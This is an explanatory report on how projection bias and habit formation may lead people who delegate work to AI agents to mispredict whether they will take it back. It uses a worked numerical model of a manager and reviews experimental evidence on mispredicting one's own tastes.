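# Projection bias and habit formation in predicting one's own preferences after delegating to AI

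## What does someone have to predict when handing decisions to an AI?

People who let an AI make decisions for them often assume that they can take those decisions back later. They also have to predict whether they will want to, and two ideas from behavioural economics matter most to how well they can do this. Habit formation means that doing something now raises the later desire or tendency to do it. Projection bias means correctly predicting the direction in which one's tastes will change but underestimating the size of the change. If delegating to an AI is habit-forming, someone with projection bias will expect to miss making decisions more than they will. Economists have studied such forecasts for food, exercise and social media. For AI the evidence is recent, and no published study appears to have followed people through a long period of delegation and compared their forecasts with what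 they then did.

Suppose the manager of a forty-person department lets an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) write the weekly schedule, shortlist job applicants and move money between budget lines. She does this in October, ahead of her busiest quarter, and plans to take back all three tasks in January.

In this report, the manager is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI acts. *Delegation* means letting an AI make a decision or do a task that the principal used to handle. *Resuming control* means handling the decision or task oneself again after a period of delegation.

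Resuming control takes more than holding the right to decide. Suppose the manager signs every job offer throughout the autumn, but the agent has read two hundred applications and she has read only the five it passed on. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide on paper, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support in organisations, applies this distinction to argue that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep formal sign-off. On that view, the manager resumes control of hiring only when she goes back to reading applications. The paper also states the premise that makes delegation look safe in the standard theories: the organisation can always revise its own decision boundaries. Her firm can do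 so in January, but she has to guess in October whether she will ask it to.

### Tastes, skill and trust

In January the manager will compare doing the work herself with leaving it to the agent. Leaving aside the agent's fees, she takes a job back if

*results of her own decisions + pleasure of deciding − felt effort > results she expects from the agent.*

Any of these four terms can change during the autumn. The pleasure of deciding includes her pride in a team she picked herself. Felt effort is how burdensome an evening of scheduling seems to her, and it may seem worse after three months without one. Both are tastes, so no fact about schedules or software could show her to be wrong about them.

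The results of someone's own decisions depend on her skill, which may fade without practice. Her expectations of the agent depend on trust, which here means her belief about how well it performs, and that belief can be false. *Autonomy by Design*, an analysis of AI decision support in medicine, finance and education, makes a similar distinction between the competence to make informed judgments in a field and the capacity to form one's own values and preferences there.

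A change in taste can be hard to distinguish from a loss of skill. A schedule takes longer to write when one is out of practice, so some of the extra effort the manager feels in January may come from lost skill. Her taste has changed only if the work would feel more burdensome at the same level of skill.

Trust is easier to isolate, because researchers can ask people how accurate they think an AI is and then watch what they do. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) did this with grammar, travel and image-question tasks. Participants who were more confident that the AI would be right were much more likely to hand it a decision. They revised their beliefs in the correct direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. If the same holds over a quarter, the manager's trust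 in January will lag behind the agent's record, whether that record is good or bad.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults with experience of AI how much of the task they would want an AI to do in various everyday and work scenarios, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). With the other factors held constant, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 points more desired automation, and each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling with 0.08 points less. People who had already used AI for the same task wanted 0.16 points more. Using AI may have made them want more of it, or people who already liked the idea may have been more likely to try it. The survey can't show which, because it was taken at a single moment.

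Usage records alone also cannot show whether people's tastes have changed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a study of Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom. The report attributed the trend to growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product. A change in taste could also have contributed.

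### What deciding is worth for its own sake

Experimental economists have measured the pleasure of deciding by finding out how much money people give up to keep a decision that someone else could make as well or better.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, had participants play a game between a principal and an agent, both human. Whoever held the decision right chose between two versions of a project and paid for the effort that set its chance of success. The principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent before letting him decide. At that minimum, by her own account, keeping the decision and delegating it were equally attractive. Each option was by then equivalent to a lottery with known odds and prizes, so the experimenters could later show her the same lotteries stripped of any mention of the game and ask what each was worth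 to her in cash. If she cared only about the money (and the other things the lotteries captured, such as risk), the two should have been worth the same. Any gap measures what she had been willing to forgo in order to decide:

*cash value of keeping control + intrinsic value of the decision right = cash value of delegating.*

Bartling and colleagues reported in the 2013 working paper that participants valued the delegation lotteries an average of 16.7 percent more than the control lotteries. The premium rose with the stakes. It also rose as the interests of principal and agent became more aligned, so sharing interests with the delegate did not make people more willing to give up the decision.

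Overconfidence could also lead people to keep decisions. To account for this, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, asked participants how likely they and a partner were to answer particular quiz questions correctly, then let them bet on one or the other. Participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of choices if they had maximised their expected earnings according to their own stated odds. They actually bet on themselves in 64.9 percent, and the average participant was willing to sacrifice 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings from the bets to stay in control. Overconfidence can't explain the gap because the comparison uses each person's own beliefs.

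The premium for making a choice oneself shrinks when one is indifferent between the options. *Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, June 2026) reports an experiment with 1,422 online participants. The researchers first looked for two lotteries that each participant valued equally, then asked what the participant would pay to pick one personally instead of having another person pick. The average was 5.0 percent of the expected value at stake, but responses varied: 53.8 percent would pay to choose, 19.1 percent would pay nothing either way, and 27.1 percent would pay to have someone else choose. So the manager may never have had a taste for deciding, in which case there is less of it to lose over the autumn.

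These figures come from different tasks, so I would not expect them to agree. Bartling and colleagues combined choice with effort and power over another person's payoff, while Freundt and colleagues offered only choice. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tested separately whether people in France and Japan value independence from others, power and self-reliance. Only self-reliance mattered significantly in either country.

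These findings partly carry over when the delegate is a machine. When Freundt and colleagues replaced the human delegate with a coin toss, the average premium halved but stayed above zero, though a coin is a poor stand-in for a capable agent. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) tested an AI agent alongside a human one in hiring and forecasting tasks. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. The natural interpretation, which Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf favour, is that people are reluctant to use algorithms less because they distrust AI than because they generally like making decisions themselves.

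Both of the manager's tastes also appear in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI help in negotiation. People who preferred an AI that only advised them mentioned staying in control, while those who preferred an AI that negotiated for them mentioned being spared mental work. Some who turned the AI down said they did not trust it, so taste did not explain every choice.

A shift in taste could by itself change whether the manager delegates. Suppose the agent's budget decisions are worth 10 percent more to her than her own, and that felt effort plays no part. With a control premium of 16.7 percent, she would keep the budgets in a normal quarter. With a premium of 5 percent, she would leave them with the agent. If three months of delegation lowered her premium from the first figure to the second, she would not take the budgets back, even though her skill, her trust and the agent had not changed.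 Whether delegation has this effect on people is unknown. Bartling and colleagues found that a person's premium in one game correlated with their premium in the others, and took this as a sign of a fairly stable preference. But their experiment lasted ten rounds in a laboratory, so it did not test whether the premium changes after months of delegating.

### Four errors that look alike

If January passes and the agent is still writing the schedule, an observer might suspect that the manager forecast badly. She could have gone wrong in any of these ways:

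- She may have *mispredicted her tastes*, expecting to miss the work more, or to mind the effort less, than she does.
- She may suffer from *present bias*, which gives immediate costs and benefits extra weight: she foresaw her tastes correctly, but each Monday the tedium of starting again looms larger than the benefits that would follow.
- She may have *misjudged the AI's quality*, and so left it with work that it does worse than she thinks, or been surprised by how good it is.
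- She may have *mispredicted her skill*, not realising how rusty three months away would make her.

The remedy depends on the cause. An audit of the agent's shortlists would correct a mistaken belief about quality, practice would restore skill, and a deadline with a penalty might overcome present bias. If she no longer enjoys deciding, none of these would bring the enjoyment back. It is also possible that she made no error, and that in October she foresaw the change and planned for it.

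### Why the forecast matters

A handover needs less justification if the person believes it is reversible. The manager would examine the agent far more strictly if she were giving up hiring for good. The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), in which participants acted as firms setting prices against each other. Some could hand pricing to an algorithm at the start of each multi-round game; others received its recommendations and could override them. Those who could override the algorithm delegated more. This fits the idea, although the experiment tested overriding single decisions, not taking back a whole job after months away.

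Wheeler and colleagues found a similar wish in people's own words. One respondent wanted an AI to act autonomously but bring major changes back for review. The researchers describe this pattern as common, though by their own coding only 8.8 percent of usable answers explicitly kept review, override or the final decision for the human. An override button lets such people step in, but its value as a safeguard also depends on whether they will still be inclined to use it. A person with projection bias would overestimate that future inclination.

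The same issue arises for whole societies. *Gradual disempowerment* is the slow loss of human influence as people and institutions hand more functions to AI, without any seizure of power. Anyone who replies that people will take functions back if they dislike where things are going is assuming that people will still want to, and that their preferences will not have shifted along with the handover.

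The problem would remain even if the AI had *intent alignment*, meaning that it tries to do what its principal wants. Suppose the manager's agent is aligned in this sense and she tells it in January to carry on. The agent does so without malfunctioning, but her October self might still have objected.

It is hard to tell how much work people now delegate to AI, because the published figures mostly measure use. Anthropic (2026) reported in its March Economic Index that in 49 percent of jobs, people had used Claude, its AI model, for at least a quarter of the tasks. That figure came from its previous report and barely changed in the new data. Using Claude for a task can mean asking it for advice, so the figure doesn't show that people had delegated a quarter of their work. A later Anthropic study, covering October 2025 to April 2026, comes closer to measuring delegation. It found that Claude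 Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. They mostly do software work, and The Decoder's report described agents as barely present in other fields. The manager who delegates her schedules, shortlists and budgets is therefore somewhat ahead of common practice.

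## How does projection bias affect handing over control and taking it back?

Projection bias may lead someone to hand over a decision too readily and then fail to take it back. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, gave the bias a mathematical form that later researchers have adopted. They had food, cigarettes and household spending in mind, not AI, but their formula can also be applied to the manager's choice. Applying it shows how strong the bias would have to be, and what else would have to be true, for the bias to stop her resuming control in January.

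### The formula

Economists write u(c, s) for utility, the satisfaction a person gets at a given moment. Here c is what she does or consumes, and s is her *state*, a number that sums up her past behaviour and determines her present tastes. For the manager, c is 1 when she delegates and 0 when she decides for herself, and s measures how used to delegating she is.

Suppose her state today is s′, and she wants to know how much she will enjoy c on a later date, when her state will be s. The correct answer is u(c, s). Loewenstein and colleagues assume that she predicts a mixture of the correct answer and her present taste:

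*predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′).*

The strength of the bias is α. At 0 she predicts her future tastes correctly, and at 1 she assumes they will be the same as her present ones. At 0.7 her forecast lies seven-tenths of the way from her actual future taste to her present taste. For any α between 0 and 1, she predicts the direction of change correctly, because her forecast lies between the two.

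The person in this model understands her habit in one sense. She correctly foresees the path of s, so the manager knows in October that by January she will be thoroughly used to the agent. What she underestimates is the effect on her tastes. Loewenstein and colleagues remark that it would make little difference if she misjudged how far her state would move instead. (A different possibility is that people forecast the whole change correctly and then choose as if it would not happen.)

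In Loewenstein and colleagues' model, a person with projection bias is unaware of the error and always believes she will stick to her current plan. They concede that real people may know about the tendency in general. Many shoppers have heard that they shouldn't buy food when hungry, but they can still misjudge how much they will want to eat next week.

People can misjudge their future tastes and still keep to their plans. In a working-paper version, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) proved that people with projection bias do so if the difference in utility between any two options does not depend on the state. They give the example of a student who smokes at college and intends to quit at graduation. She may badly underestimate how much smoking will harm her health and still quit on schedule if she predicted her craving correctly, but she may keep smoking if she underestimated the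 craving. Likewise, delegation could leave the manager less happy at work than she expected without affecting her plan for January. The plan is at risk only if delegation changes how much she values deciding relative to delegating.

### Habits with and without a budget

The best-known results in the 2003 paper concern a person who has a fixed income to spend over her lifetime. Her state is a *habit stock*, which moves each period towards whatever she has just consumed:

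*s(t) = (1 − γ) × s(t − 1) + γ × c(t − 1).*

The parameter γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how quickly habits form and fade. At γ = 1, a person's habit stock depends only on her consumption in the previous period, and at a low γ it changes slowly. Her utility depends on how far her consumption exceeds her habit stock, so a standard of living gives her less pleasure once she is used to it. Her best plan is usually to start modestly and spend a little more each period.

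Loewenstein and colleagues proved three results on how projection bias distorts this plan, for a person who would not be better off first breaking an old habit. First, she spends too much early in life and too little later, because she underestimates how quickly she will get used to luxury. Second, as she gets used to it, she revises her plans and spends more in the present than she had intended. They proved this second result for three periods, under a common assumption about how the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. Third, income becomes more valuable to her than she expected, so she might decide to work longer hours or retire later.

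These results depend on a fixed income, so they don't show that people will delegate too much at first and then even more than they planned. Someone who overspends at thirty has less to spend at sixty, which is why the first result includes too little consumption late in life. The manager has no such limit on delegation. If she delegates her schedules in the autumn, she still has just as many to delegate in the spring, so nothing forces her to cut back.

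An earlier version of the paper is a closer match because it has no budget. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) modelled a free, addictive product that a person either uses or refuses in each of two periods. Using it lowers her general well-being later and makes the product harder to refuse. Projection bias about either effect leads her to use the product too much, but only bias about the second causes her to depart from her plans. That bias makes her underestimate how likely she is to use the product tomorrow after using it today, and how likely she is to refuse it tomorrow after refusing it today.

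The second half of that result means that someone considering giving up a habit will underestimate how much easier each abstention makes the next one.

### A busy quarter

We can apply this second model to the manager's choice by adding periods and defining the habit stock as in the 2003 paper. The numbers are illustrative. Each period lasts three weeks, so the busy quarter takes four periods, and six ordinary periods follow. Her skill, her trust and the agent's performance stay the same, so only her tastes can change.

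In an ordinary period, the value to her of doing the work herself, relative to delegating it, is

*4 − 10s.*

In October she is not used to delegating at all, so s = 0 and she prefers deciding by 4. At s = 0.4 she would be indifferent, and at s = 1 she would prefer delegating by 6. Her time is scarce in the busy quarter, which adds 6 per period to the value of delegating. With γ = 0.5, each period of delegation moves her state halfway to 1, and each period of deciding moves it halfway back to 0. She makes only two choices. In October she either delegates for the whole quarter or doesn't delegate at all. If she has delegated, in January she either resumes control for good or never does.

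If she keeps control throughout, s stays at 0. Each busy period is worth 4 − 6 = −2 and each ordinary period is worth 4, for a total of −8 + 24 = 16. If she delegates for the quarter, those four periods are worth 0, since every figure is relative to delegating, and s rises to 0.9375. The table below shows what happens if she then resumes control, and what she would predict at two different times if α were 0.7.

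| Period after the busy quarter | Habit stock, s | True value of deciding | Forecast in October | Forecast in January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | −5.4 | 1.2 | −5.4 |
| 2 | 0.47 | −0.7 | 2.6 | −4.0 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 1.7 | 3.3 | −3.3 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 2.8 | 3.6 | −2.9 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 3.4 | 3.8 | −2.7 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 3.7 | 3.9 | −2.7 |
| Total (before rounding) | | 5.5 | 18.5 | −20.9 |

Delegating and then resuming control is actually worth about 5.5, much less than 16, so a manager who predicted her tastes accurately would keep control and accept a hard quarter.

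With α at 0.7, her October forecast for any later period is 0.3 × (4 − 10s) + 0.7 × 4, or 4 − 3s. She knows that a habit will form, but she expects its effect to be only three-tenths of its actual size. On this forecast, delegating and then resuming is worth 18.5, so she hands over the work, intending to take it back.

In January her present taste is 4 − 9.375 = −5.375, and she now projects that value. Her forecast becomes −2.6 − 3s, which is negative for every value of s. The total over the six periods is −20.9, so she leaves the work with the agent. Resuming control would have made her better off by 5.5. She never resumes, so she ends with a total of zero instead of the 16 she could have had by keeping control from the start.

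The manager has made two different errors. In October she expected to enjoy even her first period back in control, but she would have hated it. In January she values that first period accurately, because it is the present, but predicts that the work's value to her will never turn positive, although it does in the third period back. She still expects an improvement, from −5.4 to −2.7, so she is right about the direction of the change on both occasions.

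After one period of delegation, her state is 0.5, and her forecast of the total value of resuming after the busy quarter has fallen from 18.5 to −2.5. So by late October, well before January, she would no longer intend to take the work back, although she has learned nothing new about the agent or the job.

A manager with present bias might also leave the work with the agent in January, but she would expect to enjoy making her own decisions again once she resumed, whereas the manager in the example never expects to enjoy it. To help tell the two biases apart, researchers could ask people who have delegated for months how they expect to feel six months after resuming, as well as whether they plan to resume.

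### Why she does not correct the mistake as she goes

Wrong plans can be harmless if people can revise them. *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (Kaufmann, 2021) applies the same formula to tiredness. A rested person underestimates how unpleasant work will feel later in the day, and a tired person overestimates how unpleasant work would feel when they are rested.

He gives the example of Anna, a student with an α of 0.5 who is preparing for an exam. Each hour of study is worth 3 to her, and the unpleasantness of studying equals the number of hours she has already done. She first plans to study for six hours. After two hours, she plans on four in total. After three, she stops, which is the right amount. Her earlier plans were wrong, but she stopped at the right time because at each moment she only had to compare the benefit of continuing with how unpleasant studying felt just then, and people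 with projection bias perceive their present feelings correctly.

The manager cannot rely on this kind of correction. The first two periods back are unpleasant and the benefits come afterwards, so she can't tell whether resuming is worthwhile from how it feels at the time. She has to rely on a biased forecast. Kaufmann similarly says that the result fails when a commitment is hard to reverse or when the reward comes only after a minimum amount of work.

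A short period of deciding for herself could, however, improve her forecast enough for her to resume control. Suppose the agent is unavailable for the first period in January and she has to do the work herself, though she would rather not. Her state falls to 0.47, and her forecast for the remaining five periods rises to 0.9. That is still far below the true figure of 10.9, but it is above zero, so she keeps doing the work herself.

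### When the result disappears

The outcome depends on the numbers, especially α. With everything else unchanged, the manager hands over the work in October only if her α is above about 0.57. But once she has delegated for the quarter, an α of about 0.15 is enough to stop her from resuming it. It takes less bias to cause the January error because she projects a strong present dislike onto six periods at once, and the true benefit of resuming is small.

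So a manager with an α of 0.3 would refuse the agent given the choice, but if her firm made her use it for the quarter, she would then choose to keep it. With an α of 0.1, she would refuse it in October and would take the work back in January if her firm had made her use it.

Loewenstein and colleagues point out that α = 0 corresponds to what earlier economists called *rational habits*, in which people fully account for how their behaviour will change their tastes, and α = 1 to *myopic habits*, in which they do not account for it at all. At α = 1, in October the manager would expect delegating and resuming to be worth the full 24, as if no habit would form, and in January she would expect resuming to be worth −32.

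A person with an α of 0 can still form a habit and can still choose to delegate. If the busy quarter added 9 per period to the value of delegating instead of 6, keeping control would be worth only 4. An accurate forecaster would then delegate for the quarter, go through two bad periods in January and February, and come out ahead with 5.5. A manager with an α of 0.7 would also delegate in October, this time correctly, and her only mistake would be never taking the work back.

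The effect of the habit's speed, γ, is less obvious. The next table keeps α at 0.7 and the other original numbers, so keeping control is still worth 16.

| γ | True value of delegating, then resuming | October forecast of the same | January forecast of resuming | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 17.6 | 22.1 | 17.3 | She delegates, rightly, and resumes |
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 | 4.7 | She delegates, wrongly, but resumes |
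| 0.5 | 5.5 | 18.5 | −20.9 | She delegates, wrongly, and never resumes |
| 1 | 14.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 | She delegates, wrongly, and never resumes |

When habits form very slowly, four periods of delegation barely change her tastes, so she has little to mispredict. The trap appears once γ is above about 0.13. It persists when habits form fast, even though such habits also fade fast. At γ = 1, a single unpleasant period would fully restore her old tastes, and the true loss from the habit is only 10. But in January she projects her present dislike onto all six periods, so she never learns that it would last only one.

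If fewer than five ordinary periods remained, the benefits of resuming control would not make up for the unpleasant start, and the manager would be right to stay with the agent. A very long future makes the case for resuming much stronger, but however many ordinary periods lie ahead, she resumes only if her α is below about 0.43.

The most important assumption is the 10 in 4 − 10s, because it makes the manager's preference reverse. If the habit reduced the value of deciding by at most 4, making it 4 − 4s, she would never prefer delegating in an ordinary period, however long she had done it. She would take the work back in January whatever her α, and handing it over for the quarter would have been the right decision, by a small margin. Projection bias can only trap someone whose tastes change enough to reverse her choice, and it is unknown whether months of delegating change real people's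 tastes that much.

The formula may also be too simple. Loewenstein and colleagues say that a single α is too restrictive as a general definition, because people may be better at imagining some states than others. In their example, a person who has eaten might predict well how she will feel when hungry, while a hungry person fails to predict how she will feel after eating. The manager could likewise have one α in October and another in January. Because even a little bias can produce the January error, reducing only the October error might not bring her back.

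### Choosing in the middle of a busy spell

So far, the manager has understood that the busy quarter is temporary. But being busy could also change how burdensome the work feels, and she might project that feeling onto later quarters too.

Loewenstein and colleagues examined this possibility in the version with the free addictive product, letting the temptation to use it vary for outside reasons, such as a stressful day. If the temptation is stronger now than it will be later, people with projection bias overestimate how often they will give in later, so they are too ready to give in now. If it is weaker now, they underestimate this and are too ready to abstain. The researchers connect this to failed attempts to quit, which people begin when their craving is low and abandon when it returns.

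The manager's choice therefore depends on when she makes it. Suppose α is 0.7 for busyness as well as for the habit. If she decides in a quiet week in September, she underestimates how oppressive the work will feel and expects keeping control to be worth 32.8, so she resolves to do without the agent. If she decides again in the first busy week, she projects the pressure onto the spring and expects keeping control to be worth −9.2, so she hands over the work with no plan to take it back. The true value of keeping control is 16 in both cases.

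A firm that asks its managers whether they want to delegate may therefore get a different answer in September than in November. The September answer is right in this example, but it would be wrong if the busy period were demanding enough to justify using the agent.

### Delegating too little

Projection bias can also lead people to refuse a handover that would suit them. Loewenstein and colleagues analyzed a similar mistake in the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. In the 2002 version of their analysis, someone who sells her coffee mug feels the loss for only one period, after which she is used to being without it. With projection bias, she expects part of the pain to continue, so she holds out for a higher price than she should. Someone who is attached to making her own decisions could likewise be too reluctant to give them up because she overestimates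 how long she would miss making them.

Changing one assumption in the manager's example illustrates this. Originally, getting used to delegation made deciding worse and left the value of delegating unchanged. Suppose instead that the value of deciding stays at zero and delegating improves with practice, as she stops missing the work. Delegating is then worth −4 + 10s. The gap between the two options is the same as before at every value of s, so she prefers the same option as before. But the habit now benefits her instead of harming her.

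Over ten periods with no busy spell, delegating throughout is worth about 40 to her in total. The first period is worth −4, the second is worth 1, and by the fourth she is gaining nearly 5 per period. But with an α of 0.7, she predicts −4 + 3s for each period, which never rises above −1. She expects to keep missing the work for all ten periods, so she puts the total at about −16 and refuses to delegate. She makes this mistake whenever her α is above about 0.5.

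Loewenstein and colleagues predict that people will buy too little of anything they would gradually come to like, and suggest that sellers offer free trials for this reason. A free trial of an AI agent would correct the manager's mistake in this second case, because she would learn after a few periods of delegating that she stops minding. In the original example, it would be her first step into the trap. She would want to keep the agent after the trial in both cases, so her wish to keep it does not show whether the trial helped her.

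## How strong is the evidence that people underestimate changes in their own tastes?

In the manager's example, an α of 0.1 did no harm, but with an α of 0.7 she never took the work back, so the size of the bias in real people matters. Researchers have fairly good evidence that the bias exists for brief changes such as hunger. Getting used to an AI agent takes longer, and for slow changes researchers have mostly compared ratings of wellbeing, which are harder to interpret.

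### Snacks chosen a week ahead

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose either fruit or an unhealthy snack, such as crisps or a chocolate bar, to receive a week later. The researchers approached some people just after lunch, when they should have been satisfied, and others late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungry. They also told each person whether the snack would arrive just after lunch or late in the afternoon. This made four groups of 50, and the table shows how many in each chose an unhealthy snack.

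| | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives when satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Satisfied when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Both rows are higher on the left, so people took their future hunger into account. But their hunger when choosing should not have affected their choice of a snack to eat a week later. If they had predicted their tastes correctly, the two rows would have been the same.

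We can get a rough α from these figures. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest looking first at the people who would be equally hungry at both times, because they had no change to mispredict. On that reading, 78 percent of people want an unhealthy snack when hungry and 26 percent when satisfied, a difference of 52 points. Satisfied people choosing for a hungry moment should have reached 78 percent but reached only 56:

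*α ≈ (78 − 56) / 52 = 0.42.*

Hungry people choosing for a satisfied moment should have come down to 26 percent but came down only to 42:

*α ≈ (42 − 26) / 52 = 0.31.*

(Another table in the paper implies 44 percent for this last group, which would make the second figure 0.35.) With only 50 people in each group, these results are consistent with an average α anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.55.

Using percentages at all is also a problem, because the formula is about how strongly a person wants something, whereas a percentage only counts how many people prefer the unhealthy snack, however slightly. If many people are close to indifferent, a small change in taste will move the percentage a lot. One can allow for this by assuming that tastes follow a bell curve and converting the percentages back into utilities. This changes the two estimates only a little, to 0.44 and 0.31.

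However, such a conversion can't show how the bias is distributed among people. The percentages would be much the same if everyone had an α of 0.37, or if 37 percent of people expected their tastes not to change and the rest predicted perfectly. These two cases would lead to very different delegation decisions. With the numbers in the manager's example, a firm where everyone had an α of 0.37 would refuse the agent in October, but would keep it if they had to use it for a quarter. In the mixed firm, 37 percent would hand over the work and never take it back, and the rest would make no mistake.

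When Read and van Leeuwen returned with the snacks, they let everyone choose again. Between 62 and 82 percent of those who had picked fruit, depending on the group, now took something unhealthy, and hardly anyone switched the other way. Projection bias can't explain this, because it also happened among people who were as hungry as when they first chose. Read and van Leeuwen attribute it to present bias, in which people want to eat well next week but have a treat now.

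The estimate of α is less secure because the advance choices may partly express what people think they ought to eat. Only 26 percent of satisfied people chose an unhealthy snack in advance for a time when they would again be satisfied, but about 70 percent of the same group took one on the spot. Hunger could weaken the motive to eat well without affecting anyone's forecast of their appetite. *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* (2019) reports that hungry people are more impatient even about rewards unrelated to food, so the hungry office workers may have cared less about their health.

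### Mugs and curiosity

Loewenstein and Adler (1995), in *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, tested whether people foresee the endowment effect. They showed students a mug and asked them to imagine owning it and state the lowest price at which they would sell it. They then gave the students the mug and asked again, this time for real money. At Carnegie Mellon University, students predicted an average of $3.73 and then asked for $5.40. At the University of Pittsburgh, the figures were $3.27 and $4.56.

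These students had no incentive to predict carefully, so a second experiment, with 106 executive-education students, gave them one. Some of them had a 50 percent chance of winning a mug, and had to state in advance a selling price that would bind them if they won. They set it at $4.16 on average. People who already had a mug asked for $5.96, and people without one valued it at $4.05 when choosing between the mug and cash. Loewenstein and Adler measured the bias with the same ratio as above:

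*(5.96 − 4.16) / (5.96 − 4.05) = 0.94.*

A more cautious comparison, using the prices the winners said they would have preferred once they had the mug, gave 0.84. Either figure would be large enough to produce both of the manager's errors. But both figures come from small groups, and a selling price can reflect more than taste. Someone might ask for more because she thinks the mug would cost that much in a shop.

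People acquire things all the time, so it is surprising that they predicted so badly. Loewenstein and Adler suggest that they get little feedback, because people notice their attachment to an object only when they are about to lose it, which rarely happens soon after they get it. They also tend to remember their past attitudes as similar to their present ones. If the manager's memory works this way, by January she may have forgotten how much she used to enjoy choosing her own team.

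Experiments in which people predict each other's prices are weaker evidence than those in which people predict their own, because the errors may have causes other than projection. In an experiment by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), described by Loewenstein and colleagues, mug owners asked for $6.37 on average and buyers offered $1.85. Owners guessed that buyers would offer $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask for $4.39, so each side's guess lay between its own price and the other side's actual price. Projection could explain this, but *Overestimating others' willingness to pay* (Frederick, 2012) documents a general tendency to overestimate what other people will pay. *Mispredicting Others' Valuations* (Kurt and Inman, 2013) reports that owners underestimate the prices other owners ask, and that buyers overestimate what other buyers offer. Projection between roles can't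 explain those errors, because people in the same role don't differ in ownership.

The bias extends beyond appetite and possessions to curiosity. Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment in which people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general knowledge quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who had tried the quiz and become curious.

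### Tiredness, craving and weather

Experiments on tedious work are especially relevant because felt effort is one of the two tastes that could keep the manager from resuming control. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) followed 100 participants for seven weeks. Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do immediately and on later dates at various wages. They wanted 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks in the present than on any future date, a sign of present bias. In an earlier draft, Augenblick and Rabin attributed a further difference of 4 to 12 percent in the number of tasks people wanted to projection bias.

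The two biases may therefore be of similar size in this kind of work, so the manager's firm shouldn't assume that present bias is the cause whenever someone puts off a tedious job.

Kaufmann cites this experiment as evidence for projection bias, but his own work is a theory of how tiredness distorts plans and adds no data. He offers projection bias as one reason students finish their theses later than they expect. The researchers who documented those delays instead argued that students underestimate how many hours the work requires. Both explanations could be true, and a late thesis is consistent with either.

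Schilbach's MIT lecture *State-dependent Preferences, Projection, and Attribution Bias* describes a study of craving by Badger and others. Patients recovering from heroin addiction said what they would pay for an extra dose of a heroin substitute to be given the following week. The median was $60 when the researchers asked shortly before a regular dose and $35 when they asked just after one. Craving at the moment of asking should have made no difference, because the patients would have had their regular dose by the time they received the extra one. However, the study had only 13 patients.

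Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) also looked for the bias among ordinary shoppers, using catalogue orders for cold-weather clothing. They examined returns because extra orders on cold days might only mean that the cold reminded people they needed a coat. According to Schilbach, customers were more likely to return an item if the weather had been cold when they ordered it, even after accounting for the temperature when it arrived. Projecting a cold day's tastes onto milder days would explain this, whereas a useful reminder shouldn't make people more likely to regret a purchase.

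Busse and others (2015) compared car sales on days with unusual weather for the time of year and found that people bought more convertibles in fine weather and more four-wheel-drive vehicles in bad weather. According to Schilbach, buyers were also more likely to return a car if they had bought it in weather that particularly suited it.

People in these studies spent large sums of their own money, which is an advantage over experiments with mugs. But the studies give less direct evidence that people misjudge their future tastes. Schilbach points out that someone who wrongly expects the cold to last will behave just like someone who misjudges how much she will want a coat in mild weather. The manager could make the first mistake too, handing over her budgets because she thinks the busy season will never end.

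### Getting used to illness

People take months or years to adapt to a serious illness, so studies of patients are closer to the timescale of delegating to AI. Loewenstein and colleagues review several. On a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), healthy people predicted that life on long-term kidney dialysis would rate 0.39, while patients rated their own lives at 0.56. For a colostomy, an operation that redirects the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, the 2002 version of their paper gives 0.80 for healthy people's predictions and 0.92 for patients' ratings.

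Those studies compared different people, but Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel (2001) followed the same patients over a year. They asked people waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life in a year, with and without a transplant, and asked them to report their actual quality of life a year later. Patients who had received a kidney reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who had not received one reported a higher quality of life than they had predicted, so both groups had exaggerated the difference a transplant would make.

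People's ratings of their whole lives may be unreliable because they have to remember and summarise a great deal. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tried to avoid this problem by having dialysis patients and similar healthy people report their mood at moments during an ordinary week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, contrary to what healthy people had expected. The study had only 49 respondents, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, so it could have missed a modest difference.

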